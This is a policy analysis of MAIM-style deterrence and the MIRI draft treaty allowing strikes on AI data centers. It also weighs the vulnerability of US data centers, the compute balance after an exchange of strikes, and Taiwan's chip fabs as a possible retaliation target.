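Mutual vulnerability to strikes on data centers restrains a state only if it has valuable data centers of its own. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. If Russia bombed an American training data center, the United States would have few comparable Russian ones to bomb in return, so it would have to hit something else or not retaliate.

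### What happens after an attack

Under Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), neither superpower dares to launch its nuclear missiles because the other could still retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM has no equivalent threat, since nobody knows whether a victim of AI sabotage could identify the attacker or retaliate effectively.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation." Under MAD a state strikes because someone has attacked it, whereas under MAIM it strikes because a rival's project looks dangerous. The victim doesn't need to know who sabotaged its project. B may decide not to race simply because it expects somebody to stop it.

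That answers the objection about why A would strike, but leaves open what B would do afterwards. B can retaliate even if the theory doesn't depend on it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose no limit on B's response. Their escalation ladder is meant for A, which is supposed to start with mild actions and escalate slowly, but B could answer a cyberattack with missiles. They discuss a rival that ignores sabotage and hardens its project. They say other states would then know that its intentions were hostile and could "justifiably consider sober next steps." They don't say what those steps are or where they would end.

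The comparison of MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force doesn't help much, because Iran couldn't destroy American nuclear facilities in return, while China could attack American data centers.

There is weak evidence that sabotage and retaliation could stay limited. MIRI reports on two war games about superintelligence in which the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both carried on more slowly. Abecassis calls this stable but warns that he has seen few games. Players also risk nothing by showing restraint, while real leaders would have to explain to their public why they had not retaliated. The games suggest that rivals might tolerate secret sabotage, which leaders can ignore because few people know about it, but they are much less informative about missiles. They also count against MAIM as a deterrent, since the players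 expected sabotage and kept building.

### Knowing when to strike

Before it attacks, A has to know that B is close to something dangerous. Arnold, a political scientist, thinks A will often get this wrong. Data centers and chips are fairly easy to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms and from learning more from the same data. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which cost much less to build than leading American models and surprised senior officials in Washington. The work is also spread across many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. More spying could make matters worse, because an agent who learns how advanced a rival is may also steal the means to catch up.

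A could make two mistakes. It might see B stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and bomb a harmless project, or it might miss a new kind of model and let B win. If A believes that B's victory would mean permanent domination, it will accept a high risk of bombing a harmless project. B knows this and may strike first. Arnold calls the result a "preemptive spiral," and it's one way A's willingness to strike could lead to an attack on A even if A has attacked no one.

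Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM. Governments would be suspicious and poorly informed anyway, and inspections would make them less so. They are partly right, since a government could panic without MAIM. But it can act on a mistake much faster if its generals have already prepared the attack, announced the conditions for it and kept their targets exposed. MIRI also points out that the route to inspections is circular. A is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to make B accept inspectors, but without inspectors A can't tell when to carry out the threat. A could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, such as B's other industries, but B would probably see that as blackmail.

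Even with perfect information, A wouldn't know which stage of B's work should trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this line is very late and leaves little time to respond if progress then accelerates, and that a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. AI already does part of the work of building AI, and its share can grow a little with every model. Rendall and colleagues think heavy use of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of the process.

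Hendrycks and Khoja think critics exaggerate both problems. By their account, most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have hinted that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. Laws also work despite using vague words such as "reasonable."

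The comparison with the power grid is weak because the two governments could disagree about whether forbidden AI research had happened at all. Everyone would notice a national blackout, so the only uncertainty there is how the United States would respond. The legal comparison has a similar weakness, because a court decides what "reasonable" means, and no one has that role between the United States and China.

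MIRI would rather draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centers, because a rival could monitor those activities much more easily. But the United States is already far past any such line, so it would have to dismantle much of its own industry, or at least bring it under control, before threatening anyone else's.

### Whether a strike would stop the project

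Attacks on AI projects may only delay them. Developers watch training runs closely and save copies along the way, so they can return to the last good copy after sabotage. MIRI adds that a worm designed to wreck chips would have to work on different kinds of hardware run by different companies, and operators could turn off the power when they noticed it. Even Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably reached only about 11 percent of those it could have hit. Missiles destroy more, but Wildeford and Delaney note that a country can rebuild a data center, move training elsewhere or put new facilities underground.

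Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the American research organization RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He earlier wrote a commentary on MAIM, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller.

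If only a few data centers could train the most advanced models, as Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize, A would not need to hit hundreds of targets. These data centers cost billions of dollars, produce too much heat to be built underground easily, and depend on a fragile supply of chips. Protecting them would take considerable time and effort and make B's project less competitive, so in their view even a threat that A never carries out hinders B.

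This reply makes sabotage look practical for now, but doesn't show that it would deter anyone. Rehman and his coauthors argued that it wouldn't. B loses about as much by giving up its project under A's threat as it would if it carried on and A destroyed the project, so it might as well carry on and hope that A is bluffing.

Hendrycks and Khoja grant, for the sake of argument, that MAIM might not stop a determined state from racing. They say it would still be useful, because it could steer that state away from the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and make it spend money on protection.

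Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that it will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that the harm it suffers will outweigh the gains from success. MIRI argues that MAIM begins as deterrence by denial but tends to become deterrence by punishment. If sabotage only delays B, and B thinks it is competing for control of the world, A has to threaten B's power stations or ports as well as its AI project to deter it. B would then have far more reason to retaliate and no reason to limit its retaliation to data centers.

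A government may see exposed data centers as stabilizing or dangerous, depending on which theory it accepts. Hendrycks and Khoja find them reassuring because no state can make a bid for dominance while others can stop it. Mazarr thinks they invite attack and wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI facilities so that nobody could hope to gain from striking first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

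If A protects its own data centers and then bombs B's, it breaks the bargain that MAIM depends on, because B can no longer restrain A in the same way. B might respond by attacking whatever A has left unprotected. A's protections would probably make a strike on its data centers less likely to succeed, but they wouldn't make B more willing to accept the loss of its own.

### The risk of a wider war

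China would have to consider how the United States might respond to sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on a data center would presumably be even more dangerous. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage wouldn't be credible.

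Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same vague American nuclear threat as a success, because it seems to have protected the power grid from cyberattacks. But if it works that well, it should also discourage China from attacking an American data center, provided that Washington treated the data center as critical infrastructure. That is hard to reconcile with MAIM, which depends on a believable Chinese threat to sabotage American AI projects.

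Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks as harmless as training a model. They make an exception for a rival's AI that is visibly improving itself at great speed. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to prevent a shift in power, and a government might do so again. That seems the most plausible case for a strike on a great power, but the attacker would be frightened and short of time, and so likely to skip the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. Mazarr and his coauthors feared that a world of such threats would become a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

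Hendrycks and Khoja mainly respond that the danger of war comes from superintelligence and that MAIM reduces it. They prefer clear warnings and gradual steps to a surprise attack. They also say that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect governments to become more willing to accept sabotage as self-preservation once they understand what superintelligence could do.

If that prediction comes true, A would gain the political license it lacks today, and B would gain it too. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney observed that the world saw AI training as normal and missile attacks on data centers as unacceptable. The strikes of 2026 have made such attacks more familiar, at least in wartime, but they haven't made training look like aggression, because none of the attackers was trying to stop a dangerous model.

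Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise each other not to attack any AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, so no single moment would force a government to choose between striking and submitting. He also argues that MAIM is based on a misunderstanding of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. In his scheme, each side keeps many ways to retaliate, so an attacker can't expect to go unpunished. Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to achieve much by themselves. The scheme also depends heavily on his forecast of gradual progress, because if one country suddenly pulled ahead, the other would be strongly tempted to break its promise.

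The United States could also try to protect its own data centers without promising anything about China's. Wildeford and Delaney describe a version in which it commits to massive retaliation, hardens its projects and hides its progress, though they call this risky. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a milder public commitment to respond to attacks on American AI infrastructure with measures such as sanctions. It calls the lack of a clear policy a significant gap in US strategy. Such a policy would be hard to combine with MAIM, because the United States would be threatening to punish the same kind of sabotage it reserved the right to commit.

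### A treaty that permits strikes

Other researchers want governments to agree on what is forbidden before anyone attacks. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of MIRI, called in *Time* magazine for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. He wrote that countries that joined should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike," even in a country that hadn't joined. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that some governments may not understand the danger and that a ban would need strict enforcement.

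Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI turned the idea into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition and accept the same limits as the other members. No member could use more than a trillion trillion arithmetic operations to train a model, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took. Members would need approval and monitoring for training runs above a hundredth of that limit. They would have to keep large groups of AI chips in monitored facilities, with "large" set at 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025.

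Under Article XII, which deals with violations, a member with credible evidence that any state is building superintelligence or is about to start may take "Protective Actions," which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing hardware. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the member must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish what it is attacking, why, and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government.

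Under the article, members also agree not to treat a justified Protective Action as aggression, and not to answer it with reprisals or even sanctions. If A bombed a forbidden training run in B, B would already have promised not to bomb A's data center in return. B could attack A only if A was also breaking the rules. This promise, which MAIM lacks, is the clearest attempt in either proposal to keep one strike from leading to another.

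A common limit would also avoid the charge of double standards. Under MAIM, A might destroy B's project while continuing its own, and B could fairly say that A was forbidding others to do what it did itself. Under the treaty, A would already have stopped its own project. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would have to give up its lead in AI. If A secretly started again, B would have the same right to attack A's data center that A has to attack B's.

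The United States and China would be under the same ban as other states but would have more say over how to apply it. They would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement, and their own verification programs would have access to everything the treaty's technical body learned.

The promise not to retaliate would also be hard to uphold after an attack. A could decide by itself that the evidence against B was credible, and the council would review the attack only afterwards. B would deny having broken the treaty and say that A's attack was unjustified, so the ban on reprisals didn't apply. If A were the United States or China, it would take part in judging its own conduct. The draft requires consensus on the council for a surprise inspection, and if a ruling against A also required consensus, A could block it.

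The treaty's legal basis is also open to challenge. Article XII relies on the right of self-defense, which it says may require preemptive action against superintelligence. Most lawyers today would reject that argument for the same reasons they would reject A's strike in the scenario. Between members, the treaty could rely on consent, which is an exception to the ban on force. But a government whose data center was under attack would surely say it had withdrawn consent.

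### When a great power refuses to join

Scher and colleagues would allow Protective Actions against countries outside the treaty, but those countries haven't consented to them, and a treaty can't take away the rights of a state that never signed it. The coalition would have to claim self-defense or get authorization from the Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto. The nonmember would also have made no promise not to retaliate. If the coalition bombed its data center, the nonmember would have a strong claim to be the victim of an armed attack, and could use force to stop further attacks.

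Yudkowsky has acknowledged that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to threaten countries that hadn't joined it. He cites Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor as a precedent, but the Security Council condemned that raid. He has also said that the threat should hold even against a country that has nuclear weapons and threatens to use them. He argues that a nuclear exchange would leave survivors, whereas superintelligence would not. A government would need to be very confident that superintelligence would kill everyone before acting on this argument. The country being threatened presumably doesn't believe that, since it chose not to join the alliance.

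*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, suggests that a treaty might not need military enforcement, because the prospect of conflict would deter leaders from starting a race if they all understood how dangerous it was. This is plausible for states that already share that fear, but the treaty needs enforcement mostly against states that don't, as Scher and colleagues argue in defense of Article XII. They want force available as a last resort against governments that wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them.

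Their proposal works best against a small country facing the United States and China together. Such a country would depend on others for chips, so sanctions might be enough to stop it. The precedents they list for forceful action concern Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. They don't claim that the treaty could work without both leading powers. If China stayed out, the United States would be threatening a nuclear-armed rival on its own judgment, as under MAIM. The main difference is that the United States would have given up its own advanced training, which would make the threat less hypocritical but just as dangerous.

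### China's view of the danger

Both proposals depend on China seeing superintelligence as an urgent threat. Hendrycks and Khoja say that many American national security analysts understand the stakes, and they infer from this that "we should assume" Chinese analysts do too.

Mazarr, by contrast, writes that, according to most reports on official thinking in China, experts there don't expect the country to fall suddenly and disastrously behind. They see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model, and China's open models, though less powerful, can win influence abroad. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to accept a halt.

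These are outsiders' summaries, and Chinese military planners may privately think otherwise. If the summaries are right, China currently has little reason to bomb an American data center to stop a model, or to accept limits on its own. An American strike justified by the dangers of superintelligence would make no sense to the people it was supposed to persuade. They would probably see it as an attempt to keep China behind, and would decide how to retaliate on that basis.

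## How exposed the United States' own data centers are

If the United States destroyed a Chinese AI data center, China's ability to retaliate in kind would depend on which American data centers it could reach and how much their loss would harm the United States. Most are on US soil, which few countries can strike with missiles, and any country that did would risk nuclear war. The data centers that American companies own abroad are easier to hit.

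### How much the United States has to lose

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) groups chips by owner instead of location, so an Amazon chip in the Gulf counts as American. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent.

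The Chinese figures are less certain. The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" through 2025, a unit based on the computing power of Nvidia's H100 chip. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own count of verified Chinese systems as a lower bound because China's computing infrastructure is opaque. But smuggling alone can't close the gap with the United States, since even 1.6 million is less than a tenth of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted worldwide.

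Stanford HAI also counted 5,427 data centers of all kinds in the United States, but a much smaller number do most of the computing that a rival would want to stop. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, 86 sites around the world held about 44 percent of all AI compute in September 2026. Epoch AI now tracks 99 sites, and the five largest, all American, account for more than a quarter of the group's computing capacity, measured in megawatts. Fifteen of the 99 are in Texas, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each.

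The largest American AI data center is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates its cost at $35.8 billion by June 2026 and $58 billion by early 2027. Microsoft is building a campus in Wisconsin that should have nearly twice Colossus 2's present power capacity when complete in 2028. These figures are outsiders' estimates based on satellite images, permits and company statements. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

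The American industry as a whole could afford to replace a campus like this. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital investments in 2025 and may spend $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026. The most expensive campus in the country costs less than a tenth of their 2025 total, although a smaller owner might not survive losing a campus that expensive.

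Time would be a bigger obstacle than money to replacing a destroyed data center. Workers began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, the first group of chips was running by October, and the site had reached 946 megawatts by June 2026. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites generally go from empty land to operation in under two years. Rebuilding after an attack could be slower. Nvidia reported in late 2025 that it expected $500 billion in orders for its newest chips over two years, and IFP, a Washington think tank, describes the supply of AI chips as already constrained. Electricity is also in short supply. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) cites an estimate that 60 percent of the data center capacity planned for 2027 had stalled by May 2026.

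The owner of a destroyed campus would have some advantages over a newcomer because it would already have the land, the permits and perhaps a working grid connection. Washington could also give it priority. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct private production in an emergency, and a bill in Congress, H.R. 5927, would extend it to selected AI projects.

### Why they are hard to protect, and what protects them

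Martin writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that an ordinary data center has historically covered about 100,000 square feet, roughly two football fields, and that the ones used to train the most advanced models can be much larger. Owners can't easily hide buildings of that size, and they can't move them when a threat appears.

A company can guard its own data center, but it usually relies on others for some of its electricity and water. Those suppliers answer to different regulators, and the American Security Project complains that no federal body oversees the points where their systems connect. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that technology companies have strong security teams but no air defenses of their own.

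Distance makes up for much of this in the United States. The drones that hit data centers in the Gulf and in Russia came from neighboring countries, whereas China and Russia would have to attack most American sites from another continent. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that America was "blessed with an enviable geostrategic position," according to her office's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*.

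Missile defense adds less protection against the strongest rivals. US intelligence agencies say China and Russia are building weapons that can get past it, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Flags Expanding Missile, Cyber Threats to US*.

Backup sites make an attack less rewarding, though they can't stop one. After Iran damaged Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, most customers resumed work from copies elsewhere, but Amazon could not recover data stored only at two of the sites. An AI developer could likewise resume training from a saved copy of its model if it found enough chips. The United States has plenty of chips doing other work, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says that the leading developers don't use most of the world's supply. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* says that companies are increasingly interested in spreading one training run over several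 campuses.

But the American Security Project says that only about 1 percent of data center space is available, so a developer that lost its campus would probably have to displace customers already using the chips it needed. Keeping a complete duplicate of a $36 billion campus on standby would avoid this, but few companies would pay for one.

The strongest protection is probably China's fear of U.S. retaliation. A missile launched at Ohio from another continent is easy to trace, and American commanders couldn't be sure until it landed that it wasn't carrying a nuclear warhead. Even if the strike succeeded, it would destroy only one of dozens of campuses.

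The Intercept nevertheless suggests that data centers could revive Cold War fears about living near missile silos, which the United States clustered in the thinly populated Upper Midwest to draw Soviet warheads away from cities. But Soviet planners had reason to strike silos early in a war, before the missiles inside could launch. An enemy has less reason to rush to strike a data center that trains commercial models, though it might be quicker to strike one that runs military operations.

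### Missiles, hacking and sabotage

New Kerala's *US Intel Warns* reports that US intelligence agencies expect the number of missiles threatening the American homeland to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. North Korea has already shown that it has missiles with the range to reach the United States, and the agencies say Pakistan is developing missiles that could do so. These figures measure what rivals could do and are little evidence of whether they would fire a long-range missile at a data center. If rivals gain many accurate missiles with conventional warheads, a limited strike on American soil becomes easier to imagine.

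Officials and former officials worry more about hacking in the near term. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee in April that Russia and China were both more likely to launch cyberattacks than missiles against the American homeland. Montgomery (2026) described a Chinese campaign, Volt Typhoon, in which state-backed hackers entered American transportation, energy and water networks and then lay dormant. US intelligence officials say China sought this access for use in a future crisis. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates civilian cyber defense, concluded in 2024 that the hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

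So China has already shown that it can remotely reach some of the services data centers depend on, without firing a weapon. The public evidence doesn't show how much damage it could do to AI in particular. Cutting off a data center's power for a day would do far less damage than destroying its chips, but even a short interruption can be expensive. In October 2025 an internal error at Amazon disrupted airlines, banks and payment apps for less than a day, and may have cost billions of dollars. Montgomery expects deliberate sabotage to cause a longer and worse outage. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the official assessment still understates the danger from hackers.

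Covert physical sabotage is the hardest of these threats to judge. The American Security Project thinks Americans are more likely than foreign agents to attack a data center in the United States, and it mentions protesters who have used homemade explosives. But when intruders get into data centers, it considers rival states the most likely and most capable culprits. Companies have no general duty to report such intrusions, so neither the public nor the government knows how common they are.

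The safer a method is for China, the less useful it is as retaliation for an American strike. A covert attack can't deter a second strike unless Washington knows China was responsible, and revealing that, even privately, would make China somewhat less safe. A missile strike would leave no doubt about China's role, but it would be much riskier.

### American data centers abroad

China or another rival could instead strike an American-owned data center in a third country. The strike would hurt an American company without hitting American soil, and legally it would be an attack on the host country. The United States might still respond with force, but it could more easily decide against war. Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf suggest that some governments are willing to take this risk, at least when they are already fighting the United States.

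Data centers in the Gulf are still at risk. Iran's security chief warned in October 2026 that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed. Microsoft, Oracle and Google also have data centers in the region, and Martin doubts that any of the American companies can credibly promise customers the disruption won't happen again. The United Arab Emirates is reportedly reviewing its plans for Stargate UAE, a proposed ten-square-mile AI campus that Iran has threatened.

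The exposure of an American data center abroad depends heavily on its host country. OpenAI has existing or planned Stargate projects in Norway and Japan, both US treaty allies. Russia or China would therefore risk war with the United States by bombing those sites, much as they would by bombing one in Texas. The American commitment is vaguer elsewhere. The American Security Project says that no legal framework defines the US government's obligations to privately owned American AI facilities abroad. It fears that host countries will buy from Chinese companies instead if these facilities keep attracting attacks.

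Nearly three-quarters of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States, so destroying a data center in the Gulf would do little to delay the next American model. It would still embarrass Washington and harm local customers, which makes foreign sites better suited to retaliation than to slowing American AI.

### What the government has done and said

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan treated data center construction as a matter of national security and called for high-security standards for data centers that serve the military and intelligence agencies. The American Security Project reported in June 2026 that the government had not yet produced those standards.

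Other federal rules apply to commercial data centers. *Data Center Security* (2026), by the American law firm WilmerHale, lists the main ones. The government can review foreign investment in data centers and purchases of land near military bases. It also restricts foreign access to some sensitive data and limits exports of advanced chips. These rules make spying and some kinds of sabotage harder, but they don't protect against missile strikes.

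Much of the debate concerns whether data centers should count as critical infrastructure. The government recognizes 16 sectors whose failure would endanger the country, including energy and water, and assigns each to a lead agency. AI data centers fall partly under communications and partly under information technology. The American Security Project wants to make them a seventeenth sector, so that one agency would be in charge of preparing for attacks and leading the response.

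In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a broader AI sector that would also include chips and models. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* explains that designation would give companies free help with cybersecurity and recovery, and warnings tailored to the threats they face. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects at least the most advanced models to be designated eventually, but predicts that agencies will fight over who takes charge.

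The obvious candidate, CISA, has been shrinking. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 and that the president's budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs. But CISA's acting director had told employees that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people, so the administration may be changing course. In July, the Department of Homeland Security launched ANCHOR-CI, a program for sharing information with companies, to replace an advisory council it had suspended the year before. The program lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, which could bring in a large AI developer without a new designation.

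CISA is also moving away from treating everything in a sector alike. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* quotes CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, about focusing on the "crown jewels" whose loss would do the most harm. This seems to suit AI, since a few dozen campuses matter far more to a rival than thousands of smaller data centers. It could also make those campuses more obvious targets, although their size already makes them stand out.

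None of these measures amounts to defending data centers against another country's armed forces. The American Security Project estimates that $2 billion in extra cyber and physical defenses by 2030 would close the existing gaps, compared with at least $500 billion for the additional computing capacity it recommends. The $2 billion might pay for better locks, guards and software, but would hardly cover air defense around every major campus.

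The US government doesn't seem to have stated publicly what it would do if another country struck a data center on American soil. Congress has required the Pentagon to study part of the problem. Section 1543 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 calls for a study, due in December 2026, of how to deter cyberattacks on defense data systems and the infrastructure that supports them.

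Washington's silence about how it would respond has some advantages. It avoids promising a war over every damaged building and leaves rivals to fear the worst. Vagueness probably does little harm to deterrence against missile strikes, because any government would expect a severe response to an attack that killed people in Texas. It is riskier with hacking and sabotage, because a rival could easily persuade itself that the United States would tolerate another outage.

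Calling data centers critical infrastructure could make American threats to defend them more believable, since Washington would have said in advance that it considers them vital. But an enemy could also cite the label to try to justify an attack, even though the label wouldn't make a civilian data center a military objective.

### Who would lose more in an exchange

If data centers become normal targets, the United States may have less to lose than its rivals, because it has the most data centers and equal losses would take a smaller share of its compute. Suppose A has 75 units of compute and B has 15, a lead of 5 to 1. If each destroys 5 of the other's units, A loses a fifteenth of its compute and B loses a third. A then has 70 units and B has 10, so A's lead grows to 7 to 1.

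The effect is even stronger with Epoch AI's estimates of 72 percent for the United States and 10 percent for China. If each country lost 5 percentage points, the American lead would grow from about 7:1 to more than 13:1.

To keep A's lead from growing, B would have to destroy five units for every one it lost. This could happen because governments would attack whole buildings, and American buildings hold much more compute than Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. If A loses a campus with 5 units and B loses one with 7 percent as much, A's lead shrinks slightly.

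| Losses | A has left | B has left | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 15 | 5 to 1 |
| 5 units each | 70 | 10 | 7 to 1 |
| A fifth of each side's compute | 60 | 12 | 5 to 1 |
| One campus each, of 5 units for A and 0.35 for B | 70 | 14.65 | 4.8 to 1 |

The leader could also recover sooner. Stanford HAI found that the world's AI compute had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If both countries kept growing at that rate after losing 5 units each, A would be back to 75 in about three weeks, while B would need about four months to get back to 15. A country can regain lost compute much faster than it can rebuild a single campus because it has other campuses already under construction. Growth would surely slow during a war, and the calculation understates B's recovery time if B can't buy foreign chips. But the calculation suggests that a small exchange would be a brief setback for A.

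A's total matters less if it trains its best models in only a few places. Suppose A uses 10 of its 75 units to train frontier models, while B uses 5 of its 15. If B destroys 5 of A's training units and A destroys 5 of B's ordinary cloud units, A still has seven times as much compute as B but loses its 2-to-1 lead in training. A would presumably try to hit B's training units too, if it could tell which they were.

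How long this damage would last depends on how quickly A could switch its other chips to training. It would have 65 units available, but those chips would belong to several companies and might not be connected well enough for one very large training run. The damage could be much worse for an individual developer than for the country, especially if the developer's competitors owned the chips it needed. One of the largest American campuses already serves three AI companies, so a single strike could set back several of them.

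A could also lose more than B if its economy depended more heavily on compute. If each lost unit cost A's economy $4 billion and B's $1 billion, losing 5 units each would cost A $20 billion and B $5 billion, even as A's lead in compute grew. The United States seems to be becoming more dependent on compute. Epoch AI finds that investment in computing infrastructure rose from 0.7 to 1.4 percent of American economic output by early 2026, and the American Security Project says that 60 percent of critical infrastructure operators have adopted AI.

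Those numbers measure how much Americans spend on AI and how many of them use it, but they don't directly measure how badly Americans would miss it. A company would drop its least valuable work first if it lost a fifteenth of its compute, but losing a third would force it to cut more valuable work too. B might therefore suffer more for each unit it lost, even if its economy used less AI overall.

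By these calculations, the leader has less reason to fear a small exchange than its number of data centers suggests, which could make a first strike more tempting. B also has good reason not to reply unit for unit. It would do better to strike A's few training campuses, but those are mostly on American soil, where an attack is most dangerous. B could instead look for a target outside the United States that A's whole AI industry needs and can't quickly replace.

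## Taiwan's chip factories as a target for retaliation

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the chips in American AI data centers and nearly all of the AI chips that Nvidia designs. If the United States destroyed a Chinese data center, China could retaliate against TSMC's chip factories (fabs) rather than the data center campuses in Texas.

The fabs are about 100 miles off the Chinese coast, well within reach of ordinary missiles. Bombing them would kill few Americans and wouldn't look like the start of a nuclear attack on the United States, but it would hurt every American AI company at once. China could also call it a fair exchange. American export controls limit China's purchases of advanced AI chips, so it might never replace the ones destroyed in its data center, and without TSMC's fabs, American companies would struggle to replace their chips too.

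China might have reasons to move against Taiwan even if nobody had attacked it. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that if Chinese leaders thought they were falling hopelessly behind in AI, taking Taiwan could give them both unification and a more even race. An American strike would add a grievance to those motives.

### What TSMC makes in Taiwan and in Arizona

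Taiwanese firms make over 90 percent of the world's leading-edge chips in Taiwan, according to Templeman's *Thinking through America's baseline priorities on Taiwan* (2026). In 2025, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick considered TSMC the only company able to make enough chips for the most advanced AI models. However, Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometer chips to market before TSMC did (smaller numbers mark newer generations of chip technology), according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

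TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, as Focus Taiwan reported in September. Its 3- and 5-nanometer lines were running at full capacity, so it had no idle lines to replace any it lost.

TSMC is spending $265 billion on fabs in Arizona. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), the first fab has made 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024. TSMC expects the second to start volume production of 3-nanometer chips in the second half of 2027, and the third to make even newer chips by the end of the decade. It broke ground on the fifth on December 4, 2026, but gave no production date.

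The Arizona Commerce Authority says only about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips will be in Arizona, even after the company completes all the plants it has announced. TSMC is still expanding in Taiwan, and *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026) reports that Economic Affairs Minister Kung Ming-hsin has cited plans for 16 more plants there.

The Arizona fab also depends on Taiwan to finish its chips. An AI processor must be joined to memory and other components in a step called advanced packaging. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote in 2025 that even chips made in Arizona would have to go to Taiwan for this, and TSMC began early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026. If China shut down the Taiwanese plants now, the Arizona fab could keep running, but some of its most valuable chips might be unusable until another company could package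 them.

Arizona also gives some idea of how long replacing a destroyed fab would take. TSMC announced the project in 2020 and reached volume production more than four years later. It finished the building for the second fab in 2025, but *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that equipment would not start moving in until the last quarter of 2026. Workers then have to install the machines and get them to produce usable chips reliably, and each customer has to test its designs on the new line.

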